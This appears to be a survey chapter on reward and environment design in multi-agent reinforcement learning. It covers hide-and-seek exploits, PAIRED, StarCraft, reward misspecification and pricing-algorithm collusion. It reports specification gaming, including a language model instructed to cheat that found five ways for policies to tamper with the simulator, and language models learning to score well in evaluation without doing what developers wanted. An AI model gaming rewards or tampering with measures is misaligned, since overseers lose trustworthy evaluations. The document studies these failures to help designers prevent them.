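*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) provides the clearest experimental evidence. A language model writes the agents' policies as code, and a second model searches for better instructions, feedback and tools to give the first. This search uses a selection score in the same way as a search over rewards. Gallego ran it on Cleanup with ten agents, selecting either for efficiency or for the return of the worst-off agent. The table shows averages over two runs for each combination.

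| Policy-writing model | Selected for | Efficiency | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Efficiency | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Efficiency | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 179 |

When the search selected for efficiency, some agents cleaned permanently and lost reward while others ate the apples. When it selected for the worst-off agent, all four runs produced a way to share the work, usually by taking turns. With Gemini, sharing the work reduced efficiency very little, yet none of the four runs that selected for efficiency found a way to do it. One program controlled all ten agents, so the experiment did not test whether self-interested learners would accept their turn.

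A score can measure performance well without showing how to improve it. In Cleanup, having too few cleaners can produce the same total reward as having too many, so the language model can't tell from the total which mistake to correct. In an earlier study, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), Gallego also reported efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace to the model after each attempt. Gemini's average efficiency in Cleanup rose from 1.79 to 2.75, although results varied widely between runs. However, a measure shown to the model during the search can no longer serve as a held-out test.

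The program must also be unable to tamper with the measures. When Gallego instructed a model to cheat, it found five ways for a policy to alter the simulator. These multiplied the reward by up to 59 and also improved the social measures.

Moving the problem to the score can still be worthwhile. Counting soups is easier than deciding how much reward a cook should get for fetching an onion. A selection score is also easier to design than a training reward, because it only has to rank the few policies that the search produces, while a training reward has to remain valid when an agent is constantly looking for ways to raise it. The advantage is greatest when the agents share a countable goal. It is smaller in a social dilemma, where most of the design problem is choosing between total harvest and the worst-off agent's harvest.

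### The cost of searching

Search replaces some of the designer's time with computing time. The numbers of training runs below are calculated from the studies' settings and exclude the final tests.

| Search | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Up to 400 per task |
| Urgun and Gungor | Up to 8 per kitchen |
| GARDEN | Up to 30 for each family of scenarios, plus 3 for the default reward |

The runs differ greatly in length. Each run in GARDEN takes about five million steps, so a full search of about 33 runs takes about 165 million. If the designer reuses the reward in ten scenarios, the search amounts to about three runs per scenario. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that searches like Eureka also waste rounds because they have no way to handle uncertainty about particular parts of a reward.

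Designing rewards by hand takes effort too. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. But neither Eureka nor GARDEN reports how long people spent on the rewards it was compared with. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that descriptions in ordinary language will replace hand-written rewards in multi-agent systems. It predicts that this will save time but doesn't measure the saving.

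A designer can also combine the two methods by starting the search from a reward written by a person. Ma and colleagues did this on several two-handed robot tasks. The resulting reward always outperformed both the person's reward and one found by searching from scratch, even when the person's reward was poor. The researchers suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward.

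## Designing the environment and what agents can see

Changing the environment can change an agent's best strategy even when the reward stays the same. Suppose two agents each earn 1 point for every apple they pick, and an apple left on the tree becomes two by the next day. In an open orchard, an agent that leaves an apple will probably lose it to the other agent, so it does best to pick everything at once. If the designer puts a fence between them, each agent can come back for the apples it left, so leaving an apple for a day earns 2 points instead of 1.

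A fence is only one of the things a designer can change. The main choices are:

- **State variables:** what the environment keeps track of, such as who picked the last apple.
- **Observations:** which parts of the state each agent can see.
- **Actions:** what an agent can do, such as picking, pushing or locking a gate.
- **Physical rules:** what happens as a result, including when objects collide.
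- **Resources:** how much there is to collect and how fast it comes back.
- **Boundaries:** where agents can go and what happens if they leave.
- **Episode length:** how long the agents have, and whether they can see the clock.
- **Opponents and partners:** who else is present, and whether they are also learning.

### State and observation

A reward can depend on an earlier event only if the state contains a record of it, as with the goal of harvesting exactly one of two patches. With several agents, it also matters which of them can see that record.

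For example, agent A acts first and harvests a patch half the time. Agent B acts second. B earns 1 for harvesting a patch that A left alone, 0 for doing nothing, and −3 for harvesting a patch that A has just picked, because a second harvest kills the plants.

If the state at the second step contains only the step number, the reward function has to assign a single number to harvesting, even though B should get 1 if A didn't harvest and −3 if A did. Recording A's action in the state fixes this, but B must also be able to see the record or remember seeing what A did. If B knows what A did, it can harvest only when A didn't, which earns 0.5 on average. If B doesn't know, harvesting earns −1 on average, so its best strategy is never to harvest. B avoids harvesting because it can't tell when the penalty applies, but a designer might wrongly conclude that the penalty is too harsh.

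Giving agents more information can also help them exploit flaws in their environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent could see the network's internal state, which a player of the real game never sees. It learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting and could put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks relied on errors in the imitation, so they would not have worked in the real game.

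### Scarce apples and aggression

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested how the environment affects aggression. In their Gathering game, two agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. They can also fire a beam, which earns no reward but temporarily removes an agent from the game if it is hit twice.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent was removed after being hit. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each version and measured how often they fired while both were in the game. The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences usually appeared early in training and persisted.

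An invented example shows why both the length of the rival's absence and the supply of apples matter. Suppose an agent takes 5 steps to hit its rival, which then disappears for 25 steps. If one apple grows every 10 steps and the agents share them equally, each gets 0.05 apples per step. The attacker gives up 0.25 apples while aiming, then gains an extra 1.25 while it is alone, for a net gain of 1 apple. If the rival disappears for only 5 steps, the attacker gains an extra 0.25 and breaks even. If apples are so plentiful that each agent can pick one every 2 steps whether or not the other is there, the attacker loses 2.5 apples while aiming and gains nothing afterward.

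Patience also had a different effect in Gathering than in the repeated harvest game, where agents needed to value the future enough for restraint to be worthwhile. In Gathering, agents that valued the future more were more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. The exception was when apples were very plentiful, because removing a rival then brought no later benefit.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing either that distance or the reward for a joint capture led to more joint captures. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

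Leibo and colleagues also played cooperative and uncooperative policies against one another and put the average returns in a payoff table like that of the harvest game. Both games could produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A payoff table doesn't show how hard each strategy is to learn, so a designer who relies on it may mispredict what the agents will do. Making the intended strategy easier to carry out may help even if its payoff stays the same.

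### Speed, visibility and the opponent

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to avoid a seeker controlled by a fixed program. The hider saw only a first-person view of a square area with obstacles. It earned 0.001 for every step it survived and lost 1 if the seeker caught it. Chen and colleagues then changed one or two features at a time and trained a new hider from scratch each time.

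The last column of the table shows how accurately a simple classifier predicted, from the hider's neural network, whether the seeker could see the hider. With untrained networks, accuracy was 60% to 69%.

| Change | Average steps survived, out of 1,000 | Episodes without capture | Accuracy on own visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 45% | 75% |
| Faster hider | 526 | 34% | 78% |
| Slower hider | 73 | 1% | 81% |
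| Reward for staying out of sight | 236 | 19% | 95% |
| Reward for staying out of sight, faster hider | 406 | 33% | 63% |
| Seeker that searches at random | 277 | 23% | 95% |

The ordinary hider was faster than the seeker, so it could often escape without tracking whether it was visible. The slower hider couldn't outrun the seeker and rarely survived. Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderate disadvantage leads the network to learn the most about its surroundings. The evidence is suggestive but limited to seven variants, with one trained hider each.

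Rewarding the hider for staying out of sight more than halved its survival time, although its network learned much more about visibility. This reward added 0.001 for each step out of sight and deducted 0.001 for each step in view. A hider that dodged the seeker in plain sight for 1,000 steps would therefore earn nothing, instead of the 1 it would earn under the original reward. Making the seeker less predictable, without changing the reward, had similar effects on survival time and on what the network learned about visibility.

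### When the episode ends

Suppose two agents play the harvest game for exactly ten rounds and can count them. Both grab in the tenth round because neither can punish the other later. Since they will grab in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agents grab throughout in every equilibrium, however patient they are.

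The designer can avoid this by making the ending unpredictable. A constant 60% chance of another round has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.6, which is high enough for agents to sustain restraint by threatening to grab for ever.

However, agents sometimes need to know how much time is left. In *AutoDIME*, Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) added the elapsed time to agents' observations because it improved predictions of future reward in longer episodes. They had also enlarged the playing area, which made useful discoveries less likely, so they doubled the episode length to give agents time to cross it.

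### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using objects.

An episode lasted 240 steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96 steps, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and both teams' rewards were zero during this phase. Each team had one to three agents, and the area contained walls, two ramps and between three and nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see the positions and speeds of objects and other agents in front of it, unless something blocked its view.

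The teams developed six strategies, each in response to the one before:

| Approximate episodes of training | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to reach the shelters |
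| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps, but the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and could do so even when they weren't touching the ground. If an agent was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too.

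One or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box during the preparation phase. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. A shorter preparation phase might therefore have made this defence impractical, even with the same reward.

The agents also found other exploits:

- **Fleeing with a wall.** The playing area originally had no boundary, so hiders could pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. Dharna and colleagues say that the hiders always won this way, whereas a summary by the technology site Packt Hub says that they learned to flee with a box in rare cases. The designers enclosed the area with walls and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside it.
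- **Removing ramps.** Hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the simulator let it pass through the wall, where seekers could no longer reach it. In a smaller version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking objects outside.
- **Launching from ramps.** Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle and launch themselves upwards.

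The designers left box surfing in the game, and the hiders found their own defence against it. OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the results that the team had not known the environment supported some of these strategies.

Further tests showed that the sequence depended on the environment. Without walls, the full teams developed four strategies instead of six. One hider and one seeker without walls developed only two, and the hider ran away using a box as a movable shield.

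In another version, hiders could also earn reward by eating food while hidden. Each piece disappeared when eaten, and another appeared somewhere in a central square. When the square was a sixth as wide as the playing area, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When it was a fifth as wide, learning to do this took three times as much training. When it was a quarter as wide, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. The reward was the same each time, but protecting a larger square was harder to learn.

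The information available to the learning algorithm also mattered. During training, Baker and colleagues gave the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward access to the whole scene, including objects hidden from the agents. When they restricted it to what the agents could see and used the same amount of computing, the teams never got beyond using ramps. The agents' own observations were the same in both cases, so a designer can give the algorithm extra information during training without giving agents anything they won't have later.

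### Hide-and-seek with pretrained agents

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, revisits hide-and-seek with agents based on a pretrained AI model. The agents start with general knowledge of objects and tools, and improve by writing notes after each round to use in the next.

| | Baker and colleagues | *AgentGarten* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained neural networks | Pretrained model with no notes |
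| Observations | Positions, speeds and sizes of visible objects | First-person images |
| Actions | Forces, grabbing and locking | Short Python programs |
| Players | Teams of one to three, acting together | One hider, followed by one seeker |
| First shelters | About 25 million episodes | Round 4 |
| First use of ramps | About 100 million episodes | Round 10 |

Each round consisted of five games, so the agents reached these stages within 20 and 50 games. *AgentGarten* warns against treating this as a ratio of learning speeds, because the earlier agents had to discover from scratch that objects can block a view or that ramps can help them climb, while the new agents had to work out how to apply what they already knew, using only images. The new agents may also have seen descriptions of the original experiment during pretraining.

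The setting also removes part of the original problem, because the hider finishes preparing before the seeker starts and neither has to react to the other's movements. The results also come from only one recorded run. Still, a designer who uses pretrained agents can't assume they will need millions of episodes to find an unexpected use for an object.

### StarCraft agents that handed over control

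When Samvelyan and colleagues first trained agents in the StarCraft battles without intermediate rewards, the agents learned to run outside the area in which the learning program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over their units and fought well enough to win. The agents' reward rose and training seemed to be going well. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team discovered the problem only when they looked at the agents' behaviour.

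The reward for winning was sound, and the exploit didn't show up in the win rate because the units really were winning. But the researchers wanted agents that could control the units themselves, so they changed the boundary rules to prevent the built-in program from intervening. This exploit differs from letting enemy shields regenerate, which worked because of a flaw in the intermediate reward.

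### Letting an algorithm design the environment

A designer can also leave some features of the environment unspecified, such as the positions of walls, and have an algorithm choose them during training. The simplest method is to choose at random, but this rarely produces a structured environment such as a maze. Another method is to train a generator to minimize the agent's return, but it can do this most easily by building environments that no agent can solve.

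Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a method called PAIRED to avoid both problems. It trains a generator and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to use. For an environment θ, the method estimates the protagonist's regret as

Regret(θ) = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist),

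where U_θ is an agent's return in that environment. Regret properly means the gap between an agent's return and the best possible return, but the best is usually unknown, so the antagonist's return stands in for it. The generator and antagonist earn the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist earns its negative.

The generator earns 0 if it builds a maze with no route to the goal, because both agents then earn 0. It also earns 0 if both agents can solve the maze equally well. It does well only by building mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If agents earn more for finishing quickly, the generator does best with the easiest maze that still defeats the protagonist, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

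In practice, both agents attempt each environment several times, and the method subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. Suppose solving a maze is worth 1 and each agent solves it half the time. The difference between their averages is 0, although a perfect agent would earn 0.5 more than the protagonist. The antagonist's best attempt will probably earn 1, which gives the correct regret of 0.5. But if success depends on luck, the same calculation can give a positive regret even when no agent could do better on average.

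Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three agents are in equilibrium, with the generator and antagonist jointly playing a best response, the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret. Like other equilibrium results, this doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. They tested the agents, without further training, in mazes designed by people. The protagonist solved one difficult maze in 40% of attempts and another in 18%. Agents trained against a generator that minimised their return solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained in random environments solved neither.

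Dharna and colleagues report that PAIRED failed to train a simulated robot. PAIRED's generator could change the resistance of the robot's joints while an agent was moving. It appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This increased the estimated regret without giving the protagonist a useful challenge.

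For example, the antagonist might earn 10 against almost no resistance while the protagonist earns 0 against a force so strong that no agent could earn more. The estimated regret is 10, but the protagonist's true regret is 0.

Dharna and colleagues call the result collusion, but they never established how the generator told the agents apart. They suggest that the agents may have moved differently, so the generator could infer from the robot's current position which agent was controlling it. They also suggest that the antagonist might have learned to return to positions that the generator would recognise.

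The failure doesn't affect every version of PAIRED. In the maze experiments, the generator finishes each maze before either agent enters it, so both face the same one. Dennis and colleagues also succeeded with a simulated hopping robot, even though the generator applied forces at every step. A designer who wants to rule out unequal treatment could make the generator choose all the forces in advance and apply the same sequence to both agents. The generator could then no longer adapt the forces to an agent's movements.

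Regret is harder to estimate in games such as hide-and-seek, where a hider may earn a high reward only because the seekers are bad. Kanitscheider and Edwards therefore trained a "teacher" to choose environments in which the agents still seemed to have something to learn. The teacher placed two boxes and a ramp in a small hide-and-seek area. The researchers compared three rewards for the teacher with random placement, using at least eight training runs for each.

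| How the boxes and ramp were placed | Runs in which seekers used the ramp | Runs in which hiders then defended against it |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher rewarded when predictions of future reward were wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Teacher rewarded when two such predictions disagreed | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher rewarded when a copy of the agent chose actions differently | 60% | 36% |

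Rewarding the teacher for wrong predictions worked best here, but it has a weakness like that of the Pokémon agent that watched moving water. In maze tests, this teacher could favor environments with unpredictable outcomes, even when the agents had nothing more to learn there. Rewarding disagreement between two predictors was much more robust to this problem, because both can learn that an outcome is random and agree on its average.

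The teacher did much worse when it also chose where the agents started. Kanitscheider and Edwards suspect that random starting positions had kept it from concentrating on too few situations.

### Penalising an exploit or making it impossible

A designer who finds an exploit can often either penalise it or change the environment so that it can't happen. A penalty leaves the action available, so agents can still use it when it gains them more reward than the penalty takes away. To deter them, the designer has to detect the exploit and set the penalty high enough.

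In hide-and-seek, a hider that stays out of sight for all 144 rewarded steps earns 144. If leaving the play area brings a single penalty of 10, a hider that flees can still earn 134. If the penalty applies at every step outside, the hider loses 9 per step even while hidden, which is worse than losing 1 per step for being seen inside. Whether a penalty of 10 deters fleeing therefore depends on how often it applies.

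A penalty can also change how agents carry out a strategy without stopping them from using it. In one variant of hide-and-seek, the seekers tried to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. To keep the hiders close to the food, the environment penalised them for going near the outer walls after the preparation phase. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, while the seekers could not move, and trapped them with boxes.

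| Penalty for going near the outer walls | Training needed for the trap to appear |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion samples |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion samples |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion samples |

When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. The penalty made this trap harder to discover but didn't prevent it. The designer could prevent it by stopping hiders from moving frozen seekers.

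Changing the environment is more reliable when the designer can identify exactly what makes an exploit possible, but it may also remove strategies the designer would have liked. If the simulator had stopped agents from moving themselves when they weren't on the ground, two of the six strategies, box surfing and the defence against it, would have disappeared. The loss would matter in a study of how competition produces new behaviour, but not to a designer training real robots, which can't surf on boxes.

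A rule meant to save time can also rule out strategies. Simulated walking robots often have their episodes cut short when their torso drops below a certain height, which makes learning easier. Dharna and colleagues describe how Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many ways of moving as possible. The robot fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule is useful if the designer wants the robot to walk, but a designer who wants it to keep moving after a fall may want to remove the rule.

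In a social dilemma, the same action may both cause harm and limit it. Removing the beam from Gathering would end the shooting, and agents could still pick apples. But in the Harvest experiments, envious agents used a beam to fine others for taking too much. Without it, they would have had no way to discourage overharvesting.

In the StarCraft battles, changing the environment was probably better than adding a penalty. Letting the built-in program fight was never part of the task, so preventing it didn't take away any strategy the agents needed. A penalty for leaving the area might have discouraged agents from retreating, which they need to do in some battles. Penalties make more sense when an action is useful in some situations and harmful in others, and the designer can tell those situations apart.

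## Predicting exploits before training

A designer has to know about an exploit before penalising it or making it impossible. Designers usually discover exploits from trained agents, which can take a long time. In hide-and-seek, seekers began to ride on boxes only after about 380 million episodes. Simple arithmetic, a small simulation or a short training run for one agent can reveal some exploits much earlier.

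### Five checks

**Loops.** The designer looks for sequences of actions that return the environment to an earlier state, adds up the reward along each one and compares it with the reward for doing the task. Suppose the delivery robots earn a point for each parcel they set down, and that reusing the same parcel takes 2 steps while fetching a new one takes 20. In a 200-step episode, the loop earns 100 points and proper delivery earns 10. The designer also has to ask whether a rewarding loop serves the intended objective, because some do. For example, agents that harvest a patch and let it grow back also return to an earlier state.

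For each term in the reward, the designer writes down the easiest way to earn it, or to avoid it if it is a penalty. Suppose the reward is the average speed of all cars near a motorway junction, where ten cars are driving at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all eleven slow to 25, so the average is 25. If it stays on the slip road, the average is 300/11, or about 27.3, so the easiest way to raise the average is never to let the car join.

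**Joint gains.** Agents in a Nash equilibrium may still gain by changing their policies together. The designer therefore asks which agents could all earn more reward by cooperating in ways the designer didn't intend, and who would lose. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so a sensible place to start is with agents whose rewards rise together, such as the generator and the antagonist in PAIRED.

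To build a **reduced game**, the designer picks a few strategies for each agent, simulates every combination with scripted agents and puts the average rewards in a payoff table. The equilibria of this small game are easy to find. Mguni and colleagues recommend simulating a game with new rewards before using them, because it is generally hard to predict how agents will jointly respond to the change.

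To train a **lone exploiter**, the designer fixes the policies of all agents except one and trains that one to earn as much reward as it can. Training one agent takes much less computation than training all of them. Before the main run, the other agents can be simple scripts. In the harvest game, a lone exploiter would quickly show that agents that always show restraint can be exploited.

### An equilibrium that agents may not learn

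A reduced game may have the equilibrium the designer wants and still be a bad guide to what the agents will learn. Suppose both agents in the harvest game have a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy. Grabbing from a restrained co-player then earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the payoffs are:

| | Co-player restrains | Co-player grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| Grab | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium and gives both agents their highest reward. But if the co-player restrains itself with probability p, restraint earns 3p on average and grabbing earns 2.5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 1.5p, so restraint is better only when p is above 2/3.

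Untrained agents often choose at random, so p starts at about 1/2. Restraint then earns 1.5 and grabbing earns 1.75. If each agent changes its probability of restraint by 0.1 times the difference, the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.475 and then to about 0.446, with each step larger than the last. If the probability started at 0.7, it would rise instead.

Exploration makes this worse. An agent that acts at random in a share ε of rounds grabs in half of those, so it shows restraint with probability at most 1 − ε/2. While ε is above 2/3, that probability is below 2/3, so grabbing is the better reply even to a co-player that always shows restraint when not exploring.

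Game theorists call mutual restraint the payoff-dominant equilibrium here because both agents earn more in it than in mutual grabbing. Mutual grabbing is the risk-dominant equilibrium because grabbing is the better reply to a co-player that is equally likely to grab or show restraint. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners whose choices are partly random select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the payoff-dominant one.

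For a guilt weight β above 0.4, the same calculation gives a threshold of p = 1/(5β − 1), so restraint is the better reply to a random co-player only when the weight is above 0.6. The designer could also keep the weight at 0.5 and add a tax of 0.3 on grabbing, deducted after the guilt penalty. This lowers the threshold from 2/3 to about 0.47, so two agents that start at even odds would move towards restraint.

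### Why the checks fall short

There are far too many joint policies to inspect. Suppose two sellers each choose among 15 prices and remember only the last price each charged. A seller can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations and has 15 options in each, so it has 15²²⁵ deterministic policies, a number with 265 digits. With two prices, each seller would have 16 policies and the designer could check all 256 pairs.

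Calculating the equilibria of the full game usually takes too much computation. A reduced game avoids this problem by leaving out most strategies, but its equilibria may disappear once agents can use the omitted strategies.

A lone exploiter can also miss exploits that become useful only after the other agents adapt. Seekers had little reason to surf on boxes until the hiders had learned to lock the ramps, so an exploiter trained against earlier hiders would probably have used a ramp instead.

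Finally, the designer can't include an action in a list or payoff table if they don't know the simulator permits it. A lone exploiter may discover such an action by accident, but can easily miss it in a short run.

### More capable agents and sudden failures

A designer might hope to find exploits by training a small, cheap agent first. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed why this can fail. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. The flaws were of three kinds:

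- The proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights.
- The proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- The proxy measures only part of the environment, such as the road near a junction.

The researchers trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size as the agent switched to a different strategy.

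One of the four was a traffic proxy like the one in the motorway example. Smaller neural networks let the cars they controlled join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped them on the slip road, which raised the average speed but also the average commuting time. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have missed this problem.

Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. When cars could control their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward dropped. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy while lowering the true reward.

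In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated across episodes, even when optimising the proxy did harm. A designer therefore can't rely on a good correlation in early data to show that a proxy is safe to optimise.

Some of the failures are debatable, though. In the glucose environment, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the patient's expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. By that measure, 4,200 extra units cost about as much as one visit, but a patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the safer treatment. The result of five out of nine is also weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail, because the researchers designed these proxies to be flawed.

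More capable agents sometimes did better. When the proxy in Riverraid rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive without shooting, larger networks survived longer and scored more points in the game. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the simulator kept running, so they earned the reward without playing.

Newer work describes similar problems in language models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but superficial features can dominate the score once the model's outputs move away from familiar examples. The model learns to do well in evaluation without doing what its developers wanted, so the failure rarely looks like a collapse. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their case studies that large pretrained models have not removed these problems and can make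 them worse. Because they selected 26 striking anecdotes, their work is good evidence that exploits persist but not of how common they are.

### Sellers that learned to charge high prices

Pricing programs are a well-studied example of agents that can gain jointly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms, each using a Q-learning agent to set its product's price. The agents chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices. Each agent's reward was its own firm's profit. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

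Each firm wants its agent to earn high profits. But the operator of an online marketplace may want competition to keep prices low, so the two agents' joint gain is a problem for that designer.

A reduced game would have given a warning. In the simulated market, each unit costs 1 to supply, and firm 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' prices. If the firms can choose only the competitive price of about 1.47 or the monopoly price of about 1.93, their profits in hundredths are:

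| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.93 | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| Charge 1.47 | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

This game has the same structure as the harvest game, with high prices in place of restraint, but here cooperation between the firms harms customers. If the game repeats and each firm threatens to respond to undercutting by charging the low price forever, high prices are an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least (37 − 34)/(37 − 22), or 0.2. With more prices available, the threshold rises to about 0.4, because a firm can earn 41 by undercutting less drastically, at about 1.66. High prices can therefore be stable in both games, but the firms must be more patient than the reduced game implies. Calvano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, far above either threshold.

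Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of learning settings. Average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one agent was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Agents with no memory earned little extra profit. With a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was only 16%, and about 12% could have come from rounding the competitive price up to the next available one. The researchers therefore concluded that the agents had learned to punish undercutting.

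Learning was slow, taking an average of 850,000 pricing periods in the middle of the range of settings. Prices also stayed substantially above the competitive level with three or four firms, though the effect was weaker.

### The dispute over punishment

Asker and colleagues soon cast doubt on this explanation by finding high prices even among agents with no memory, which can't punish anyone. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that those high prices depended on how the agents explored. Asker's agents started with unrealistically high estimates for every price. Each price they tried earned less than they had estimated, so they moved on to another, and they stopped exploring once their estimates matched what they earned. When Calvano and colleagues used random exploration instead, memoryless agents almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available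 price above the unit cost of 1. Patient agents with memory still earned more than 80% of monopoly profits.

The reply distinguishes "genuine" collusion, in which punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, from "spurious" collusion, in which agents miss a chance to earn more. The spurious kind is harder for a marketplace designer to predict. Competitive pricing is the only equilibrium for memoryless agents, so a designer who analyzed a reduced game would have had reason to think such agents were safe.

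Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and also found high prices. When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in 1,013 pairs. But when the agent was forced to raise its price, the rival made a similar cut in 960 pairs. Calvano and colleagues had already noted in their 2023 reply that some standard punishment strategies respond to price rises too, though they admitted it was puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error.

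A second result is harder to reconcile with deterrence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze one agent in each pair and calculated the other's best response exactly, which is the lone-exploiter check with a perfect exploiter. The single price cut from the original test lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best response raised profit by 17.5% on average. This suggests that prices stayed high because the agents had never learned the profitable way to undercut.

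The two groups' figures differ widely. In the setting Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, about half of the pairs had reached an equilibrium, and the average agent could have gained only about 0.2%. Differences in training may explain some of the gap. Calvano and colleagues trained until the agents' strategies had been stable for 100,000 periods, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained for a fixed 2 million steps with a restart every 10,000 steps. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated their tests on only five pairs trained in the original way.

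They also matched frozen agents with partners from other runs. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Changing partners could therefore lower prices, but perhaps only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues had changed partners and let the agents keep learning, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered.

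The outcome also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), agents with deep neural networks lowered their prices after a rival's cut but generally tolerated a rise, a pattern that looks more like deliberate punishment. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which enough random exploration prevented high prices. It also notes that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices.

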